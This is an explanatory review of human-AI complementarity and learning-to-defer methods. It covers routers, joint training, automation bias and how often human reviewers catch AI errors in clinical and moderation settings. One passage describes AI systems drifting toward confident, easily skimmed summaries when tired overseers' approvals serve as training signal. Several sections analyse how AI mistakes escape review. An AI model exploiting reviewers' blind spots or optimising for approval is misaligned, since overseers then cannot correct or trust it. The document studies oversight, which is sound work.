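# AI systems trained to complement people, and the mistakes human reviewers miss

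## How people and AI systems divide decisions

Human-AI complementarity is the idea that a person and an AI system can do better together than either does alone, because they make mistakes on different cases. It comes from research on human-computer interaction and decision-making, with applications such as medical diagnosis and content moderation. More recently, AI safety researchers have adopted it as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people struggle to judge. A common approach is to give each case to whichever party is likely to handle it better. But if the AI system takes over the cases people find hard, it is unclear whether anyone will notice its mistakes on them.

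A pathologist checking whether breast cancer has spread to the lymph nodes may have to find a tiny deposit of cancer cells on a slide while many other slides wait. *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) used 127 images of lymph node slides, which a panel of pathologists had read under realistic time pressure and an expert had read with no time limit. Over 68% of the human errors fell in a group containing 10% of the slides, and two features of the image were enough to identify that group. Its slides are human-hard cases, meaning cases that people often get wrong when deciding unaided. If a system can recognise such a slide, there is good reason to let the system decide it alone.

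Suppose the AI system calls one of these slides clear when it contains cancer. No pathologist looks at the slide, because the arrangement was meant to spare them that work. A pathologist who did check it under the same time pressure might well call it clear too. The mistake may become apparent if someone reads the slide without hurrying, as the expert did, or when the disease progresses.

Accuracy figures alone cannot show whether a person and a system complement each other. Two models can each be 90% accurate while one fails exactly where clinicians fail and the other catches what clinicians miss. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals sort cases into four groups: both right, only the AI wrong, only the clinician wrong, and both wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong on 80, only the model on 60, and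 both on 15. The model makes 75 mistakes, and an unaided clinician would have got 60 of those cases right. The 15 shared mistakes are about twice what chance would produce. Some overlap is normal because certain cases are hard for everybody. Amoei and colleagues cite a classic software experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicted.

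### Four arrangements

The lymph-node system uses an arrangement in which the AI decides and may ask a person. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, describes this arrangement as one where a single party makes each decision and another component chooses which party. This component, the router, can be a fixed rule, or developers can train it on records of where people and the model each go wrong, an approach called learning to defer. People see only the cases that the router sends them.

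Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used one of the simplest possible routers, a confidence threshold. Their AI model rated whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The router kept the model's rating when the model's confidence was above 0.62 and sent the remaining 280 of 1,918 sentences to human raters. The model was right on 87.7% of all the sentences but on only 60.5% of those 280. It therefore made roughly 236 mistakes in total, about 125 of them on sentences the router did not send to people. Any router that relies on confidence in this way will keep the model's confident mistakes from human raters.

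A person can instead make every decision with AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls this the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside experts. The person can reject any wrong advice, but must first tell it apart from good advice. The same paper reports that people are not good at this and also tend to rely on advice too little overall. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies a variant in which a learned rule chooses when to show the person supporting information, such as a model's prediction. If the rule withholds a wrong prediction, the error does no harm because the person decides without it.

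In the third arrangement, review, a person checks a decision the AI has already made. For example, a content moderator sees a message with the machine's label and accepts or rejects the label, or a programmer approves the steps of an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little direction. Unlike mistaken advice, which has no effect until a person acts on it, a mistaken decision stands if the reviewer approves it without checking carefully. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who face so many requests for permission that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

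Review can also be a temporary stage. Utah has allowed an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. After that, Fortune (2026) reported, the AI can process renewals in the category independently, though some cases still go to a doctor automatically. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the pilot as still in its first phase after early results came out in May 2026. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information on the rest, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

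The 91% figure is the rate at which the AI and the physician agreed, so it would include any renewal that both wrongly thought safe. The 250 reviews can reveal mistakes that physicians spot, but they are a much weaker test for mistakes that physicians miss. This weakness matters because the reviews are the check the system must pass before it works unsupervised.

Developers also use people's judgements to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the training makes the kind they favour more likely. The raters see a sample of answers during training, but not most of what the finished system will later produce. A mistake that a rater misses does more damage than one missed by a reviewer in a clinic, because the model learns to give more answers like it. Mitchell and colleagues argue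 that approvals from tired overseers can have the same effect if developers treat approval as evidence of success, so that systems drift towards confident summaries that are easy to skim. Their argument is about incentives, and they don't report measuring the whole feedback loop.

Oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement", as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put it in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided, for instance by giving the human judge an AI critic. Some researchers prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean simply checking a large number of outputs. Complementarity appeals to these researchers because, if people and AI raters make different mistakes, a combination could supervise better than either alone. The opportunity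 is real but limited, since unaided people were right where the AI was wrong on 12.7% of the items Shi and colleagues tested, and on 8.9% in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026).

### Deciding a case and checking an answer

Those percentages describe people deciding cases by themselves. They do not measure the catch rate, d(x), which is the probability that a reviewer notices and corrects an AI error on case x. The AI error rate, e(x), is the probability that the AI system decides case x and gets it wrong. A surviving error is an AI error that remains after review. If every decision is reviewed, the probability of a surviving error on case x is e(x) multiplied by 1 − d(x).

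The experiments give little support for estimating the share of an AI's mistakes a person will catch from that person's unaided accuracy, for example by assuming that a doctor who diagnoses 80% of such cases correctly will catch 80% of the AI's mistakes on them. Shi and colleagues looked at the questions that Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, had got wrong. Committees of three unaided raters answered 36.7% of them correctly, compared with 20.6% when raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Over all the questions, human accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, so the loss would not be visible in the average alone. The comparison is observational, and the raters were choosing an answer with advice in view, which is close to checking but not identical to it.

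*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The exact sizes of these drops won't carry over to a clinic, because the AI was simulated and real products may err less often. But the readers had the skill to rate most mammograms correctly, and they often did not use it when the suggestion was wrong.

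Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Warning people about AI's weaknesses does not seem to remove it. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Those whose AI suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, and Amoei and colleagues put the loss at 14 to 18 percentage points. Clinicians' diagnoses can also influence a model that sees them before answering, which makes its answer a poor guide to what an independent second opinion would be. In another trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, the model listed every one of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

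Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. Someone who could never have found an obscure quotation can confirm it in a minute if given the page number. In the pathology example, a system that marks where it detects tumour cells shows the pathologist where to look, so a false alarm may be quick to dismiss. But if the system wrongly labels a slide clear, the pathologist has to search the whole slide to catch the mistake, which is the task that made the case hard in the first place. A human-hard case can therefore have a high catch rate for one kind of error and a low one for another.

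### The strong and weak forms of the claim

The worry about complementary AI comes in two versions, and they need different evidence.

The strong form of the claim is that complementary training itself causes a model's errors to fall where reviewers cannot catch them. Suppose developers train one model to be as accurate as possible alone and a second by joint training, in which the model and the router learn together to minimise the whole team's loss. If the strong form is right, a larger share of the second model's errors should fall on cases with low catch rates. The best-known experiment suggests the opposite. Wilder and colleagues found that joint training removed the model's errors on the slides where most human errors lay, and added errors on slides where pathologists were almost perfect. This is only partly reassuring, because their figures measure how well pathologists decide slides,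 and the pathologists in that data never had to check the model's answers.

Amoei and colleagues come close to the strong form when they warn that a model can improve on average while its errors "migrate into the strata where clinicians err". However, their framework is conceptual, and they are concerned with different causes: a deployed model changing over time and users learning to defer to it.

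The weak form of the claim is that, however developers train the model, the errors left after routing and review are mostly ones that reviewers are badly placed to catch. Review removes the errors that people notice and leaves the rest. In the invented hospital, the model makes 75 errors. If a clinician judged every case independently, and every disagreement with the model led to the right answer, review would correct 60 of those errors. The clinician would also have got the remaining 15 cases wrong.

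Routing can push in the same direction. If hurried pathologists would misread 300 of 1,000 hard slides and an AI system would misread 50, giving the system all the slides would reduce misreadings by 250. If the system's 50 errors fell at random, a second hurried reader deciding those slides unaided would still get about 35 of them right. If the errors fell among the 300 slides that hurried pathologists misread, that reader would be little help. So the weak form can be true of a system that makes far fewer errors than the people it replaced. Whether it is true of a particular system depends on how often reviewers catch that system's errors, and even the simpler counts are missing. Amoei and colleagues know of no published four-way breakdown of clinician and model errors on a hospital's own cases.

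## Learning to defer: the rule that decides who handles a case

An AI system can only make mistakes on cases it decides, so where its mistakes fall depends first on the router. In learning to defer, developers look for the router that minimises the expected loss of the person and the model as a team. A loss is a number for how bad a decision is. The simplest kind is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the expected loss on a case is the probability of error.

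### The objective and the optimal rule

Write m(x) for the model's expected loss on case x, h(x) for the person's, and c(x) for the cost of asking the person, such as a doctor's time. Let r(x) be 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if the router passes it on. The team's expected loss is the average, over all cases, of

(1 − r(x)) × m(x) + r(x) × [h(x) + c(x)]

The team bears the model's loss, m(x), if the model keeps a case, and the person's loss plus the cost of asking, h(x) + c(x), if the router passes it on. Because the router can choose separately for each case, it gets the lowest average by taking the smaller amount every time. The optimal rule is to pass a case on when h(x) + c(x) is less than m(x), and otherwise to let the model keep it.

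In the invented examples below, asking a person costs as much as one extra error in every 100 cases.

| Type of case | Model's error rate | Person's error rate plus cost of asking | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 1% | 1% + 1% | Model |
| Hard for the model only | 20% | 5% + 1% | Person |
| Hard for both, and harder for the person | 30% | 40% + 1% | Model |

The rule compares the model's skill with a person's. The model keeps cases that it gets wrong 30% of the time if a person would do worse, and passes on cases that it gets wrong only 20% of the time if a person would do much better. The whole team can therefore have a low error rate even if the AI's error rate, e(x), is high on some of the cases the model keeps.

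### How the method developed

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced learning to defer as a generalisation of rejection learning, an older method in which a model can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. A fixed penalty makes sense if whoever takes over is equally good at every case, and Madras and colleagues prove that the two objectives are then equivalent. To show how the objectives can differ, they give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without the usual dark pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the team does better when the model decides despite its uncertainty.

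Madras and colleagues simulated the decision-makers in their experiments, using neural networks with access to information that the model lacked. In one test, on data about whether defendants reoffend, they made the simulated decision-maker unreliable by flipping 30% of its predictions for defendants younger than average. Models trained to defer sent the decision-maker fewer of the cases where it was unreliable and more of those where it was reliable. The best combinations of model and decision-maker were more accurate than either the decision-maker or an ordinary model alone.

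Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, used real doctors' judgements of whether patients with diabetes needed to see a specialist, based on photographs of the back of the eye. Several doctors had graded each image independently, and a group had then agreed on a final grade, which served as the correct answer. Doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. Dividing the images between the doctors and the algorithm reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%, even though the doctors were less likely to err on only about 5% of images. Part of the gain came from the doctors having fewer images to grade, so that those images could get more than one reading.

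To divide the images, Raghu and colleagues trained one additional network to predict where doctors would err and another to predict where the algorithm would, then ranked the images by the difference between the two predictions. Judged against the doctors' agreed grades, the algorithm made no errors on the 44% of images ranked highest for automation. This is some evidence against the worry that a router sends the AI system the cases where its mistakes are hardest to notice, because in this dataset the AI system made no mistakes on a large share of the cases it was sent.

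### The surrogate loss

Developers can't easily train a neural network on the team's loss directly. Training improves a network through small changes, but most small changes leave the count of right and wrong answers the same, and the others make it jump. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if whatever minimises it also makes the best decisions under the original loss. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) provided the first consistent surrogate for learning to defer.

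Their method treats "pass" as one more possible answer. A model that chooses among ten labels gets eleven outputs, and the outputs are shares that add up to 1. For each training case, the surrogate loss is

−log(share on the correct label) − [1 if the person was right, 0 if not] × log(share on "pass")

The first part of the loss always rewards the model for raising the share on the correct label. The second part rewards it for raising the share on "pass", but only when the person got the case right. Otherwise, the loss is the same as in ordinary training.

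Suppose two labels have probabilities of 60% and 40% on a case, and the person is right on such cases 70% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag show that when the surrogate loss is at its minimum, each label's share is its probability divided by 1 plus the person's accuracy, and the share for "pass" is the person's accuracy divided by the same number. The shares are 0.6/1.7, 0.4/1.7 and 0.7/1.7, or about 35%, 24% and 41%. "Pass" has the largest share, so the case goes to the person. If the person were right only half the time, the shares would be about 40%, 27% and 33%, and the model would handle the case. Dividing everything by the same number doesn't change the order, so minimizing the surrogate leads to the optimal rule.

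Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, simulating a person by drawing from real annotators' answers. The simulated person was right on 95.2% of images. The jointly trained system was right on 96.3%, compared with 95.1% for a system that estimated the model's and the person's reliability separately and compared the two. The jointly trained model classified 52% of the images itself and was right on 99.2% of those, while the model in the comparison system classified 79% and was right on 96.1%. By these figures, joint training reduced the AI's mistakes from about 3.1% of all images to 0.4% but raised the person's from about 1.8% to 3.3%, so the person made most of the remaining errors.

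### Staged and joint training

In staged training, developers first train a model to do the whole task, or take an existing one, and then fit a router that decides which cases it handles. Raghu and colleagues worked this way. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss is designed for joint training, in which the model and router are trained together. The choice affects where errors fall, because joint training can change the mistakes the model makes, while staged training only selects among those it already makes.

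Mozannar and Sontag use a simple example to show how joint training helps. Their model can only separate two classes with a straight line, and the data come from two groups. A person classifies the larger group perfectly, but no straight line can separate its classes. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and probably separates the classes in neither. With joint training, the larger group goes to the person and the line can be fitted to the smaller one. In 200 simulations with a similar set-up, a version of their method beat one based on separately estimated confidence by 6.4 percentage points on average.

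Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) generalize the argument in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*. Once a model has been trained to handle every case, any small change that improves its results on some cases worsens them equally on others. When people take over some of the cases, the model's results on those cases no longer matter, so a small change can usually improve the team's results. Okati and colleagues prove that the original model is then no longer the best one for the team, unless the gains and losses from small changes already cancelled out within the cases passed on.

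Their training method alternates between the two tasks:

1. Start with a model trained on all the cases.
2. Rank the training cases by the model's loss minus the person's, and set aside those where the person has the greatest advantage.
3. Train the model further on the remaining cases only, then rank all the cases again with the improved model.
4. After enough rounds, train a router to predict the assignment from the case itself, because in real use nobody knows the right answer or the person's answer in advance.

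Okati and colleagues also replace the penalty for asking a person with a limit on the share of cases that people can take. The best router passes people the cases where their advantage over the model is largest, until it reaches the limit. If doctors would do better than the model on 30 cases in 100 but have time for only 10, the model keeps 20 that a doctor would have decided better. So the cases an AI system keeps need not be ones that people find hard, since it may keep some only because nobody had time for them.

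Joint training moves a model's errors only when the model is too limited, or the data too scarce, for it to do well on every case. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to learn anything, the best model gives the most probable answer in every case, regardless of who handles the others. This is true of Mozannar and Sontag's optimal solution, and joint training would not move the model's errors there. This limits the strong form of the claim, that complementary training itself pushes errors to where reviewers can't catch them. Even when joint training does move errors, the model loses accuracy on cases the person will decide, which fits what Wilder and colleagues found with the lymph node slides. Those errors do no harm while the router works properly, but they could if a hospital later used the same model alone, or if the router kept cases it should have passed on.

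Staged training remains common because developers often can't retrain the model. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) points out that language models and other classifiers may have been trained on private data, with only the finished model available to others. It therefore keeps the models fixed and trains only the deferral function.

### Several experts and language models

Recent work has mostly kept the objective and changed the setting. The rule extends naturally to several experts by sending each case to the model or expert with the lowest expected loss plus cost. The guarantees are harder to extend. Consistency applies when the model and router can take any form, but real ones come from a limited family. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) uses a stricter condition, under which minimising the surrogate should lead to an error-free model and router whenever the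 family contains such a pair. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate does not meet this condition.

*One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) lets a system consult several parties about the same case, which an ordinary router can't do. *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (2025) avoids training a router and relies instead on explicit estimates of the model's uncertainty. It does so because a learned router needs many cases annotated by the experts and is closely tied to those experts, while real teams change.

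An expert's answer can also be useful without being accurate. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that follows changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Their system learns to correct such an answer after paying for it, and on four test streams it had lower total costs than seven methods that used the answers unchanged. The system corrects only experts' answers, so when it keeps a case, it issues its own prediction unchanged.

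Work on language models is at an earlier stage. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) applies deferral to models that answer questions by extracting passages from a text. It describes routing individual tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces one at a time, as ongoing work. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose doubtful answers go into a queue for human experts. One way to measure the model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. The router has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. It defers an answer when the expected harm from an error outweighs the burden of asking an expert, including the delay to everyone else in the queue. When the queue is full, the system sends every answer without expert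 review, including doubtful ones.

Saketos and colleagues point out that such a system can get stuck overestimating the model's accuracy, because it finds out whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. If early results make the model look more reliable than it is at some level of confidence, the system starts accepting answers at that level without review and gets no more evidence to correct the estimate. They propose using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy, so that the system keeps asking experts until they have reviewed enough answers. They prove that the losses from learning this way stay close to the lowest possible, and they tested the method with Qwen language models on mathematics and medical questions.

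Pessimism corrects the average for each level of confidence, but the model's confident mistakes still go unreviewed, as with any router that relies on confidence. The analysis also assumes that experts are always correct, so it doesn't cover questions that experts get wrong.

### What the rule takes for granted

To learn the optimal rule, developers need the true answer for each training case as well as the person's answer. Raghu and colleagues could use grades that several doctors had agreed on. But if the "true" answer is just the person's own answer, the person appears perfect, and the rule sends every case to the person unless training penalises asking. If the labels come from other people who tend to make the same mistake, training counts the mistake as correct and penalises a model that gets the case right.

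For some decisions, the records show only the outcome of the action someone took. A lender learns how a customer responded to the interest rate it offered, but not how they would have responded to a different one. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) observe in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* that earlier work on deferral assumed a label for every training case. They developed a way to train the model and the router jointly from these incomplete records.

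Most methods also assume that the person's skill stays the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) model performance as a curve that rises while a person warms up and then falls, so that each further case the system sends them makes them slightly worse at later ones. Mou and colleagues instead let the router learn from the person's recent record of right and wrong answers. With a simulated annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply during the session, this raised the team's accuracy on photographs from 90.4% to 93.7%.

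As the person tires, the model keeps more cases. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight if the model is wrong, and they recommend that experts remain able to override it. They also note that a router that rarely passes cases on can't detect when the person has recovered. A tired person is probably a worse reviewer too. If so, the model would decide more cases just as people became less likely to catch its mistakes. Their experiments don't test this, because nobody reviews the cases the model keeps.

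Changing conditions cause similar trouble for the model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson et al. (2026) argue against relying on a single deferral rule in a changing environment. Their systems switch between rules based on their own uncertainty, and detected fraud better than existing methods.

The most important assumption for oversight is that no one reviews a decision after it is made. The objective includes the model's loss, the person's loss and the cost of asking, but not the catch rate, d(x). The objectives in Madras, Raghu, Mozannar and Sontag, Okati and the more recent papers that state theirs in full also omit it. These objectives therefore treat every mistake the model makes on a case it keeps as final.

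Suppose a model misreads 10% of two types of X-ray, and a doctor deciding alone would misread 20% of both. The rule gives both types to the model and assigns them the same loss. If a reviewer then catches 90% of the model's mistakes on the first type but only 10% on the second, one error remains in every 100 X-rays of the first type and nine in every 100 of the second. More training on the original objective would not reveal this difference, because the objective has no term for the mistakes a reviewer catches.

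Raghu and colleagues come closest to including one. They consider multiplying the algorithm's errors by a fixed weight, partly because errors made through automation may be difficult to identify and correct. With a weight of 2 and no penalty for asking the person, the algorithm handles a case only if its error rate is less than half the person's. The weight is the same for every case, so an obvious mistake counts as much as one nobody would notice.

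### The no free lunch theorem

Learning to defer needs records of how the person and the model each did on the same cases. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) shows that a simpler rule, following whichever of the two is more confident, can backfire even if both are perfectly calibrated. When a calibrated doctor gives scans a 60% chance of showing cancer, 60% of them do.

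The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions and to any fixed rule for combining the parties' probabilities into one answer. A rule guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the least accurate party must in effect follow the same party every time, except when another party is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities or following the most confident party can therefore, in some situations, be less accurate than every party involved.

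This invented example uses the construction in their proof. A doctor and an AI system each assess 68 scans, 12 of which show cancer.

| Number of scans | Truth | Doctor's probability of cancer | AI's probability of cancer | Answer of the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Cancer | 60% | 20% | Clear (wrong) |
| 4 | Clear | 60% | 0% | Clear |
| 24 | Clear | 0% | 20% | Clear |
| 6 | Cancer | 20% | 60% | Clear (wrong) |
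| 4 | Clear | 0% | 60% | Clear |
| 24 | Clear | 20% | 0% | Clear |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives ten scans a 60% probability of cancer, and six of them show cancer. The doctor gives another thirty scans a 20% probability, and six of those show cancer. The same figures hold for the AI. Each makes 10 mistakes working alone. Following whichever is more confident produces 12 mistakes, because it means calling every scan clear and missing all the cancers.

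The AI's 20% is correct as an average over thirty scans, but when the AI says 20% and the doctor says 60%, the scan always shows cancer. Calibration describes each party separately, not how their judgements combine. A router trained on past scans could learn the pattern. It would give the doctor the scans where the doctor says 60% and the AI says 20%, give the AI the scans where the numbers are reversed, and let whichever party is certain decide the rest. All 68 answers would then be right. Peng and colleagues therefore name learning to defer as one way around their result. The theorem shows only that calibration alone can't guarantee that following confidence works, not that following confidence usually fails.

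The exception for certainty allows a limited kind of teamwork. One party decides every case, and the other overrides it only to correct obvious errors. These corrections can only help, because a calibrated party is never wrong when it is completely certain. Peng and colleagues compare this arrangement to the automated systems that make line calls in tennis and offside calls in soccer.

Suppose the AI decides all 68 scans and the doctor overrides it only when certain. The doctor corrects the AI's four false alarms, which reduces the mistakes from 10 to 6. The remaining six are all missed cancers. The doctor would have called all six correctly working alone, but was only 60% sure that each was cancer, so the AI's answer stands.

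## Training a model for the cases people find hard

If complementary training shifts errors to where reviewers can't catch them, the effect should appear in joint training, which can change the mistakes a model makes. In the best-known test, Wilder and colleagues compared joint training with staged training of the same system (their "fixed" approach), using lymph node slides and images of galaxies.

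### The combined loss

The system sees a case and decides whether to pay a cost, c, for a person's answer. During training this decision is a matter of degree. The query probability, q, can take any value between 0 and 1, and the system's answer is a blend of the person's answer, with weight q, and the model's, with weight 1 − q. If the loss is the logarithm used in the last section, the combined loss on each training case is

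−log(q × [1 if the person was right, 0 if not] + (1 − q) × share the model gives the correct label) + c × q

Wilder and colleagues also tried calculating the person's loss and the model's loss separately and averaging them, but training this way was often unstable. Training was smoother when they blended the person's and the model's answers before calculating the loss.

A high query probability, q, weakens the model's training signal. Suppose the person was right about a case, and the model could raise the probability it gives the correct label from 50% to 90%. If q is 0.1, this improvement reduces the loss by 0.50. If q is 0.9, the reduction is only 0.04, because the person's answer already makes up most of the blend. Training therefore does little to improve the model on cases that a person will probably answer correctly.

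If the person was wrong, the same improvement reduces the loss by 0.59 whatever the value of q. With this loss, the signal therefore weakens only on cases that people get right. Cases that people get wrong also lower q, because asking the person made the blend worse.

In use, the system asks a person when q is greater than (1 − q) multiplied by the model's highest probability. With q at 0.45, the system would decide alone if the model were 95% confident but would ask if the model were 60% confident.

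### The value of asking

Wilder and colleagues also built a version that explicitly calculates whether a person's answer is worth its cost. It has three small neural networks. The first uses the case alone to estimate the probability that each possible answer is correct, the second predicts what the person would say, and the third re-estimates the probabilities once the person has answered. Before consulting the person, the system calculates the expected improvement by averaging over the answers they might give. It consults them if that improvement is greater than the cost.

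Suppose a slide has a 30% chance of showing cancer. Calling it clear would be right 70% of the time. If a pathologist's opinion would raise that to 90%, asking adds 20 percentage points. On another slide with the same 30% chance, any cancer would be so small that a pathologist would probably miss it, so asking might raise accuracy only to 75%. If the system treats asking as equivalent to losing 10 points of accuracy, it asks about the first slide and decides the second alone.

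In the fixed version, Wilder and colleagues trained each of the three networks separately for its own task. In the joint version, they replaced the sharp choices in the calculation, such as "ask" or "don't ask", with smooth approximations so that they could train all three networks together on the combined loss. They also recalibrated the networks at regular intervals during training, because the calculation only works if the probabilities are realistic.

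### Galaxies and lymph nodes

The galaxy images came from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort galaxies into five classes. Wilder and colleagues used 10,000 images for training and 4,000 for testing. They treated one volunteer's label as the person's answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the correct answer.

The slides came from CAMELYON16, a competition to detect the spread of breast cancer. A large image-recognition network first estimated the probability of cancer in each small patch of a slide. Wilder and colleagues then summarised these probabilities with features such as the size of the largest suspicious region, and gave the features to the small networks that worked with the pathologists' answers. They could train the image network on another 270 slides without panel readings, but could learn how people and the model complement each other only from the 127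 slides with panel readings.

The table shows how much joint training reduced total loss for the version that calculates the value of asking. Total loss includes mistakes and the cost of asking. The averages and ranges cover different costs of asking. A negative number means joint training did worse.

| Task | Size of the networks | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
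| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 hidden units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
| Slides | One layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| Slides | Two layers, 20 hidden units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| Slides | Two layers, 50 hidden units | 0.03% | 0% to 2.3% |

Joint training helped most with the smallest networks. A small network can't fit every case well, so it matters which cases it fits. Joint training also helped more when Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, which raised the average reduction for the largest slide networks from 0.03% to 1.7%.

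The most important result for oversight is that joint training eliminated the model's errors in the region where the pathologists made most of theirs. That region held over 68% of the pathologists' errors but only 10% of the slides, and the fixed model's error rate there was 0.29. In exchange, the jointly trained model made more errors in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Total loss fell by 2%.

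This counts against the strong form of the claim. The errors moved in this direction because the combined loss penalizes the model's mistakes much more when a person would also have been wrong than when the person would have answered correctly.

The galaxy results show a similar trade-off. On one of the five classes, the jointly trained model made more errors than the fixed model when each worked alone, but fewer when each worked with a person. The jointly trained system asked people about that class slightly more often, but Wilder and colleagues say the extra questions can't explain all of the improvement.

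### How far the result goes

Ten per cent of 127 slides is about 13, and an error rate of 0.29 on 13 slides is about four mistakes. A result based on so few slides could easily differ on another set. Wilder and colleagues report that not all the differences between joint and fixed training were statistically significant for this version of the system on the slides, although those on the galaxy task were.

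The shift in errors also appeared in the largest slide network. Joint training barely changed that network's average total loss, so someone comparing only total losses would have missed the shift.

A larger problem is that the pathologists never reviewed the model's answers, so the experiment didn't measure the catch rate, d(x). They might miss the model's mistakes even on slides they read almost perfectly on their own, especially if they had come to trust it.

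The errors that joint training added do little harm as long as the system passes those slides to a pathologist. The mistakes that reach patients unreviewed are on the slides the system keeps, which include the ones people find hard. In this experiment, the model made no errors in the region where people made most of theirs. On another task, even a jointly trained model might sometimes fail on such cases. The unreviewed mistakes could then still be concentrated there, although there should be fewer than without joint training.

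### When people see the model's mistakes

When Wilder and colleagues' system refers a case to a person, the person simply answers it, so a poor model answer on an easy case does no harm. A poor answer can do harm if the AI gives advice on every case and the person makes the final decision.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied an early version of this problem in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020). In their set-up, a person either accepts the AI's recommendation or ignores it and solves the case. The person earns 1 point for a correct decision and loses points for a mistake and for the effort of solving a case. In the main experiments, a mistake loses 1 point, the effort loses half a point, and the person is always right when solving a case. Solving a case is therefore worth 0.5 points. Accepting advice is worth at least that much on average if the AI has at least a 75% chance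 of being right, so a rational person who believes the AI's stated confidence accepts when it is 75% or higher.

The person ignores the AI's answer when its confidence is below 75%. Training a model on the team's expected score thus gives up accuracy on uncertain cases to produce more answers above that threshold. While the model remains uncertain, small changes to it don't affect the score, so training from a random start made no progress. Bansal and colleagues had to start from a model they had already trained for accuracy.

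Bansal and colleagues tested two simple kinds of model on two artificial datasets and four real ones, covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. On the hospital data, team training raised the linear model's expected score from 0.694 to 0.760 and lowered its accuracy from 88.1% to 87.7%. The expected score depends on the probabilities the model assigns. When they counted only whether the final decisions were right or wrong, however, team training lowered the score from 0.800 to 0.765. This second score fell on all four real datasets, with both kinds of model. They repeated the comparison on simplified data with a search that could not get stuck, and the mismatch between the two scores remained.

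The argument that the most accurate AI may not be the best teammate is stronger than the evidence that this training method produces a better one. The method also increased the number of confident answers, which people in this set-up accept without checking. Bansal and colleagues warn that such a policy can be dangerous in practice. Their simulated person is equally accurate on every case, so the experiments can't show whether the remaining errors fall on cases people find hard.

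### Trust lost on easy cases

In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) accounted for two things that Bansal and colleagues left out: people find some cases harder than others, and their trust depends on what they have seen the AI do. They argue that people judge an AI largely by how often it agrees with them on cases where they feel sure. An AI that specialises in hard cases may do badly on easy ones, and people who notice this may ignore its good advice on the hard ones.

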